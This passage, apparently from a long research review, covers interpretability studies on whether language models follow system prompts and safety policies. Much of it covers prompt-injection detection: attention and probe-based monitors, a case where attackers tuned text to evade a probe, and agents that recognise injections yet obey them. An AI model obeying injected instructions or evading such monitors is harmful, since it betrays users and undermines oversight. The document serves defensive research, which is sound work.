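| Delete all of it | The answer depended on some part of the policy, perhaps not the relevant rule | Training may have been enough, or no rule applied |
| Delete one rule | The answer probably depended on that rule, if shuffling the list has no such effect | Another rule or training may cover the case |
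| Reverse one rule | The written rule can control the answer | Training may outweigh the rule, at least in this direction |
| Reword one rule | The answer depends partly on phrasing | A change after one of the other edits is easier to trust |

### How many layers does a system prompt change?

These tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) examined the hidden states of 17 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 general questions under 20 different system prompts and compared the hidden states with those from a run without a system prompt.

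Their measure is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For one layer, let X be a table of the hidden states without the system prompt, with a row for each token and a column for each number in the hidden state. Y is the same table with the system prompt. After subtracting each column's average from its entries,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ squares all the entries of a table, adds them up and takes the square root. If each hidden state were a single number, CKA would be the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. It is 1 if the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both runs, and 0 if the two patterns have nothing in common.

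Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the 100 questions and counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95. The table gives the share of changed layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
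| Domain | "You are a professional chef trained in French cuisine." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Persona prompts also changed far more layers than safety prompts did in the two largest models. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts changed 81.5% of layers and safety prompts changed 9.1%. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the safety prompts were slightly longer.

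One of the four prompts in the safety group was permissive, telling the model it had no restrictions. Usama and Chang found that its layer-by-layer CKA values had an average correlation of 0.997 with those of the restrictive prompts. They also trained a probe at each layer to identify which of the five types of prompt the model had received. The probes averaged 97.8% accuracy, with at least 85% at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. They conclude that models reliably "see" a safety prompt but don't deeply act on it, which they offer as an explanation for why jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, keep working.

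### Did the models fail to act on the safety prompts?

The biggest problem with this conclusion is the choice of questions, which covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following. Usama and Chang report no test on harmful requests. A model told to play a grumpy old man has to be grumpy in every answer, but a model told not to help hackers should answer a history question just as it would without that rule. A model that obeyed its safety prompt perfectly could therefore produce the same results. Testing whether safety prompts have only shallow effects would require repeating the measurement on requests that the prompt forbids and the model would otherwise answer.

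CKA can also miss changes that matter. Suppose each hidden state is one number, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 6. A system prompt that adds 10 to each gives 11, 12 and 16. CKA subtracts each list's average, so both lists become −2, −1 and 3, and the score is exactly 1. The same is true of longer hidden states, so if a safety prompt pushed every token's state by the same amount towards refusing, CKA would show no change at that layer. This is a realistic concern because Usama and Chang cite a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal depends on a single direction in the hidden states.

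Other kinds of small changes also barely lower CKA. Usama and Chang prove that when the system prompt changes the hidden states slightly, CKA falls at most roughly in proportion to the square of the change's size. A change of the same kind but a tenth as large lowers CKA by only about a hundredth as much.

The 0.95 cut-off also misses smaller changes. In a control with identical prompts, CKA averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so a layer at 0.98 would count as unchanged despite being more than five standard deviations below that average. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 increases the overall share of changed layers from 4–69% to 10–82%, depending on the model. The ranking of the models stays almost the same, but the finding that few layers changed depends partly on the cut-off Usama and Chang chose.

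The match between permissive and restrictive prompts has a similar weakness. Shifting the hidden states by E or by −E lowers CKA by about the same amount, so two prompts with opposite effects could have identical profiles. The correlation of 0.997 shows that both kinds of prompt change the same layers, but they could change them in different ways. Comparing it with the correlation between, say, a safety prompt and a minimal one would also make it more informative.

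The probe shows that the hidden states contain traces of the system prompt, but it may not have learned what kind of prompt each one was. Its data contained only 19 prompts, each paired with 100 questions. Unless some prompts were held out of training entirely, the probe could have just recognized the individual texts. The permissive prompt also had the same label as the restrictive ones, so the probe never had to distinguish permission from prohibition.

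Usama and Chang ran a causal test. They replaced the hidden states of the five most changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt, then measured what share of the output's lines looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, this had a clearly larger effect than replacing the five least changed layers. This is good evidence that the changed layers matter for how a model formats its output, but all ten tasks were programming tasks, so the test doesn't show that the other layers are unimportant for refusals.

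### Predicting whether a model will comply

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction. A probe on the first token's hidden state had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks it had not seen, but only 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing, on types of instruction it had not seen. Such a probe would be little help to an operator who has written a new kind of rule. Moving the hidden states in the direction the probe had found made the models slightly more likely to follow instructions, so the direction has some influence on behavior.

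*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) uses probes on the prompt alone to predict several behaviors, including failures to follow a required format, before the model starts writing. This could be useful for monitoring, but the prediction can rest on anything in the prompt that makes failure likely, such as a difficult question. The probes also learn from labels that record only whether the answer complied, so the labels don't distinguish answers that followed the instruction from answers that would have complied through training alone.

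A clearer internal representation of an instruction doesn't guarantee better compliance. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) studied models that control robots. Extra training made it easier for a probe to recover what the instruction referred to. Across instructions, however, gains in the probe's accuracy correlated only weakly (0.36) with gains in the robot's success rate, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

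Patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another, comes closer to showing that an instruction had an effect. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) did this with the hidden states of an instruction's keywords in several Llama models. Patching often changed the answer up to a certain layer but rarely did beyond it, presumably because the model had by then passed the instruction on to other tokens. An auditor could test a policy clause the same way, by running one request under two versions of the clause and copying the clause's hidden states between the runs. If the auditor patched only late layers, an influential clause could look irrelevant.

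### Does a system prompt fade in a long conversation?

Operators often find that an assistant follows its instructions at first but later drifts from them. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposed that this happens because the model's attention to the system prompt decays. In one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, attention to the system prompt fell sharply from one turn to the next but stayed roughly level within each turn. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarizes later work, including a 2026 study by Robinette and colleagues that found that compliance fell in several model architectures as conversations grew longer. *Rhea* (2025) also reports a rapid decline in standard models.

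A system prompt's share of attention falls partly because the context gets longer. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 200-token system prompt would get 10% of it in a context of 2,000 tokens and 1% in a context of 20,000. But a falling share doesn't show that the answers depend less on the prompt, for the reasons that apply to attention in general.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured the hidden states instead. Xiang put the same human-written text after two different prompts and tracked the remaining difference between the two runs. Because the text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompts. It shrank roughly as

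difference ∝ t^(−α),

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models with the same architecture. At the trained models' rate, the difference would shrink by a factor of 10 to 18 between token 16 and token 1,024. Training therefore made models forget a prompt faster. Xiang also proves that under certain conditions the difference must eventually approach zero, although the proof gives no useful limit at the lengths Xiang tested.

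*Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) instead fits the curve a·e^(−bx) + c to the prompt's effect on token probabilities. The effect decays exponentially toward a constant c, so this formula, unlike Xiang's, allows a prompt to keep some influence indefinitely. The two formulas could be hard to tell apart over the hundred or so tokens that the curve covers.

Xiang's experiment partly supports the attention explanation, because artificially raising the attention scores of the prompt's tokens stopped or reversed the fading. A mild boost also made models follow instructions better but sometimes made them repeat the instruction in their answers. Xiang nonetheless calls attention weights alone a misleading proxy for what remains of a prompt.

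The test has the same gap as the one by Usama and Chang. The text after the prompts was unrelated Wikipedia text, so it gave the model little cause to attend to them. A rule about explosives could leave almost no trace during twenty turns about gardening and still take effect when someone asks about explosives, because that request gives attention heads something to match against the rule. A persona has to influence every turn, so fading may harm it more.

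In a conversation, the system prompt also shapes the model's earlier replies, which remain in the context. If the prompt told the model to answer in French, the twentieth reply will probably be in French even without the prompt, because the previous nineteen were. Deleting only the system prompt before the twentieth reply would therefore show little effect, although the prompt started the pattern. To measure the prompt's total effect, an auditor has to delete it at the start and have the model regenerate all the replies. The user's messages may then no longer fit the new replies, which makes long conversations especially difficult to audit.

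### What does quoting a policy show?

Some models write out how a policy applies before they give an answer or a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take a developer's policy as input and reason about whether a message violates it. With deliberative alignment, a training method that OpenAI described in 2024, the model instead learns the text of a safety policy during training. It recalls the relevant parts when it answers, so the policy doesn't need to be in the context.

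If gpt-oss-safeguard quotes an unusual rule that appears only in the developer's policy, it must therefore have read the rule there. If a model trained by deliberative alignment quotes a rule, it is only recalling it from its weights, perhaps inaccurately. Its context contains no policy text to delete, so testing whether the answer depended on the rule would require a second model trained on a different policy. As with citations, neither quotation shows that the verdict followed from the rule.

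OpenAI warns in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that these models' reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to apply. The report also gives their accuracy at judging a message under several policies at once, where a model is counted as right only if every verdict is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models they came from. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher. For example, with ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. But the report includes no test in which OpenAI changed the policy and kept the message the same, so it doesn't show how often the verdict would change to match the policy.

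A test could compare the policy text a model quotes with the verdict it gives. Suppose a policy lets companies keep data for 90 days, and a company has kept it for 60. An auditor could change the limit to 30 days and ask the model again whether the company complies.

| Limit the model quotes | Verdict | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | violation | The verdict followed the written limit |
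| 30 days | compliant | The model read the new limit but didn't apply it |
| 90 days | compliant | The limit came from training or from elsewhere in the context |

The deletion test by Li, Zhao and Xiao suggests that written reasoning helps a model use its rules. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 82% of cases with reasoning, compared with 64% without it. When they shuffled the rules, it kept the same verdict 89% of the time with reasoning and 80% without. But *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models on general instructions and found that reasoning can make them follow instructions less well, possibly because it draws attention away from the instruction.

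Training a guard model to give correct verdicts doesn't ensure that its explanations are accurate. Feng and colleagues rewarded their model for naming the right rules in the right format, and they note that the reward didn't depend on whether the facts in its explanation were correct. Li, Zhao and Xiao replaced most of the written reasoning with ten hidden states. Their model then outputs only a verdict and the numbers of the violated rules. This makes it about eleven times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, but an auditor has no explanation to read. To find out whether a rule affected the verdict, the auditor would have to change the rule or examine the hidden states.

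## When instructions conflict, can internal signals show which one the model followed?

When a model refuses a dangerous request, an auditor usually can't tell whether it followed its safety policy or its training, because both lead to the same answer. Conflicting instructions are easier to study. If the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, the language of the answer shows which instruction the model followed. Researchers can then check an internal signal against that result.

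Most of this research concerns prompt injection. Suppose the shop's assistant is asked to summarize an email in which an attacker has hidden a different instruction. The injection succeeds if the assistant carries out the hidden instruction, even if it also writes the summary, and fails if it only writes the summary. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models can detect conflicting instructions but usually don't mention the conflict in their answers.

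### Attention that moves away from the instruction

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) examined attention from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. When the data was harmless, some attention heads put much of this attention on the original instruction. The same heads shifted towards the injected instruction when the data contained one.

Their detector finds these heads using 30 harmless sentences and the same sentences with a simple injection added. It keeps a head if

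(m₀ − 4s₀) − (m₁ + 4s₁) > 0,

where m₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the head's attention to the original instruction on harmless data, and m₁ and s₁ are the same figures under attack. If the means are 0.60 and 0.20 and both standard deviations are 0.04, the result is 0.08 and the detector keeps the head. With standard deviations of 0.06 it would drop it. The focus score is the average attention to the original instruction over the remaining heads, and a low score signals an attack.

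In Llama-3-8B, the rule kept only 0.3% of the heads. On one dataset, those heads had an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for all heads. Across five models and two datasets, the AUC ranged from 0.97 to 1.00. These figures measure how well the detector finds injections, whether or not the model obeys them. Hung and colleagues found that more successful types of attack drew more attention away from the original instruction, but they compared types of attack, not individual answers.

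### Five signals, split by outcome

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated the attacks that worked from those that didn't. They adapted five methods to the same prompts and ran them on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B:

- Attention Tracker, which here compares attention to the user's task with attention to the external text. This leaves the first-token sink out of the calculation.
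- PIShield, a probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, trained to tell prompts with an injection from clean ones.
- The J-lens, a tool from Anthropic that translates hidden states into words the model may be about to use. A classifier then looks for concepts such as "fake" and "injection".
- An exposure probe from Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. It detects whether the latest text returned by a tool, such as an email program, contains an injection.
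- A role probe from Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, adapted to measure how much the hidden states of the external text resemble those of a system prompt.

Each model received 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts in the same format. A language model judged every response to an attack twice, and a further pass settled doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the response carried out the injected instruction. By this measure, 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the harmless texts.

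| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was much better at detecting attacks that succeeded, and PIShield was much better at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey explain this by distinguishing between recognizing an injection and being influenced by it. A blatant injection leaves a strong trace of recognition but is also easy for the model to reject. To obey an injection, the model has to carry information from it to the point where the answer forms, which is where Attention Tracker measures attention.

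The J-lens result may only show that the classifier detects refusals. The classifier also uses the first 20 tokens of the response, where a model that declines an injected instruction may well mention it.

An auditor needs to compare successful attacks with unsuccessful ones, which the table doesn't do directly. Attention Tracker's average attack score on Qwen was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for unsuccessful ones, so the score would probably separate them fairly well. But the two groups contain different texts. Of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, 234 had failed at first and succeeded after Gupta and Tembey strengthened them using a single recipe. A signal might respond to what those texts have in common instead of to whether the model obeyed them. Only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen had been strengthened this way, and the overall pattern was the same, so the recipe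 can't be the whole explanation.

### Recognizing an instruction and obeying it

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, made the direct comparison. For each attention head, they calculated

share = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data)),

where A is the total attention from the last token of the prompt. They trained one probe on these shares to detect an injection and another, using only attacks, to predict whether the model would obey it. Across six models and four tasks, the first probe detected injections perfectly. Among the attacks, however, its score predicted obedience with an AUC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the second probe. The two probes also relied on largely different heads. In Qwen3-8B, detecting an injection took about 10 heads and predicting obedience typically took 100 to 300.

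Qin and colleagues tested six versions of the developer's instructions, and attacks succeeded far more often against some versions than others. A probe could therefore predict whether an attack would succeed partly by recognizing the version. But their results for a single version suggest that the probes also use other information. When Qwen3-8B classified the sentiment of texts under the plainest instructions, 178 of 500 attacks succeeded. The two probes together would have stopped 170 of these and only about 40 of the 322 that failed. The probes may still have learned which types of attack tend to work.

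Attackers can also manipulate the signal. When they could see the obedience probe's scores and tune their text to lower them, the share of successful attacks that the system caught fell from 94.0% to 73.3% in the worst case. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't follow a piece of text if whoever wrote it had a reason to evade the probe.

Dong and colleagues found a similar gap in agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in several steps. On Qwen3-8B, probes for exposure to an injection had AUCs of 0.959 to 0.976 on new settings, while probes for the attack's eventual success had AUCs of 0.825 to 0.891. Part of this difference is probably due to timing, because the injection is already in the context when the probe reads the hidden state, but the outcome may not be determined until several steps later.

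They then examined 634 steps at which the exposure probe had correctly detected an injection. A second language model read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and its next action. In 47.0% of the steps, Qwen3-8B recognized the risk in its reasoning but took no effective defensive action. In 30.9% it didn't discuss the risk, and in 22.1% it recognized the risk and acted safely. These steps came from two especially difficult settings, so models probably fail less often in general. When a step showed written resistance, the attack eventually failed 92.9% of the time, but more than half of the steps from failed attacks showed none.

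Dong and colleagues conclude that models detect the injection internally but fail to act on that information. To address this, they started the model's reasoning with a warning whenever the probe detected an injection. In difficult settings, this cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. Adding the warning at every step cut it to 3.6%, so the protection came from the warning. Using the probe to decide when to warn reduced the disruption to ordinary work. The model completed 69.1% of harmless tasks with the probe, compared with 54.3% with constant warnings.

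In another experiment, they fed transcripts from other models into Qwen3-8B and applied Qwen3-8B's exposure probe, which detected injections about as well as the other models' own probes. This is useful for monitoring closed models, but it means the text alone is enough to produce the signal, so the probe may reveal nothing about how a particular model used an instruction.

### Whose instruction is it?

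Developers train models to give system prompts priority over users' requests, and to treat text from tools as information instead of commands. Ye and colleagues tested whether the hidden states reflect the markers that label each part of the context with its role. They put each passage of ordinary web text inside the markers for five different roles in turn, and trained a probe to predict the role from the hidden states. Because the words were the same for every role, the probe could only learn the effect of the markers.

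Ye and colleagues then applied the probe to real users' messages placed inside the markers for tool output. In four open models, the probe gave these messages an average probability of 76–88% of coming from the user and at most 20% of coming from a tool. The researchers conclude that a model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds. By their measure, text also resembled a system prompt steadily less the further it was from the start of the context, and adding system markers made no difference. Later rules in a long safety policy may therefore carry less authority than earlier ones.

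The probe's user score also predicted whether the model would obey an injected command. In 1,000 attacks on an agent, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. This is good evidence that the score can predict obedience before the model answers, but it doesn't show what causes the obedience, since the surrounding text could have raised both separately. A better test of the cause would be to change the hidden states directly and leave the text alone.

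Their claim that role boundaries don't exist inside the model also goes further than the evidence. The probe learned one pattern that the markers produce in neutral text. The model might encode the true source in another pattern, which this probe misses when the style and the markers indicate different sources. Training a probe on text in which style and markers vary independently could test this.

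Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, studied harmless conflicts between a system prompt and a user, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user asking for fewer than five. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the answer would obey the system prompt, the user or neither, with an AUC above 0.89.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Zeng pooled the three outcomes in a way that raises a probe's score for favoring the most common one. If 80% of answers obeyed the user and the rest were split evenly between the other two outcomes, a probe that ignored the hidden states and always output those proportions as its probabilities would score 0.85.

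Zeng also calculated how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through attention, to the first token of the answer. The system prompt and the user's instruction pushed in opposite directions in 25.6% of cases. But the first token reveals little about whether an answer will run to five sentences or ten. In a small causal test, Zeng shifted the hidden states in a direction meant to strengthen obedience to the system prompt. A strong shift shortened the answers whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity, so the test didn't isolate the system prompt's authority.

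### Do the signals transfer to agents?

Attention Tracker's original tests used short texts, but an agent's context can contain long emails, tables and transaction records. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. It also introduced an alternative, AttnDA, which uses every attention head and gives each its own weight. The table shows AUCs averaged over five models.

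| Training data | Test data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | Short single prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic sentences | AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker's heads did not transfer to AgentDojo. Changing the threshold couldn't have fixed this, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Choosing new heads on AgentDojo barely helped. Attention Tracker keeps only heads whose attention to the user's task falls during an attack, but in Qwen2-1.5B, that attention rose in about 42% of heads on AgentDojo. AttnDA can use both kinds of heads, which probably explains much of its advantage. AttnDA's weights also transferred poorly. When Kawasaki and Lee trained it on any of the other datasets, its AUC on AgentDojo was only 0.62 to 0.65.

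They had just 51 AgentDojo examples, so the exact figures are uncertain. Their labels also record whether an injection was present, not whether it worked. If most of these attacks failed, Gupta and Tembey's results suggest that a low score should be expected, since a model that ignores an injection may never have shifted its attention. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that Attention Tracker is poor at detecting injections than that it is poor at showing whether the model obeyed them.

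The exposure probe's performance dropped when it was transferred in the opposite direction. In Dong and colleagues' tests on new AgentDojo settings, it had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 across eight models. When Gupta and Tembey trained it on AgentDojo and applied it to their single prompts, the overall AUC was 0.836 on Qwen and 0.683 on Gemma. The two studies used different models, which could account for some of the drop.

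### When instruction and habit agree

The shop's assistant seldom receives instructions that openly conflict. More often, its system prompt forbids something it would have refused anyway. Attention Tracker can't show whether the prompt or training caused the refusal, because it compares attention to two pieces of text, and a habit learned in training doesn't appear as text in the context.

A probe for obedience would produce a score in such a case, but the score would be hard to interpret. The probe was trained on examples in which the model followed one instruction and not the other, whereas here the two instructions agree. As with probes for documents and memory, several probes could fit all the conflicts equally well and still give different scores in cases like this one. The probe that Brink and colleagues trained without conflicts also worked on conflicts, but an auditor here would need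 a probe trained on conflicts to work without them.

Even when instructions openly conflict, an auditor can't tell from the outcome alone why one lost. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist a prompt injection because it correctly represents the text as coming from a tool, or because the request resembles attacks it saw in training. In the second case, a system prompt line telling the assistant to ignore commands in emails may have had no effect. To find out, the auditor would have to remove that line and run the same email again.

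As with edited documents, conflict is a fair test if the auditor wants to know which text the model will follow when the two disagree. It could also be a starting point for studying cases where a rule agrees with the model's habits. A developer could give the assistant a harmless rule that goes against its habits, such as always quoting prices before tax, and look for an internal signal that predicts when it complies. The developer could then check for the same signal under a rule that matches its habits. Finding it would suggest that the model processes both rules in the same way, but the assistant might still have given the same answer without the second rule.
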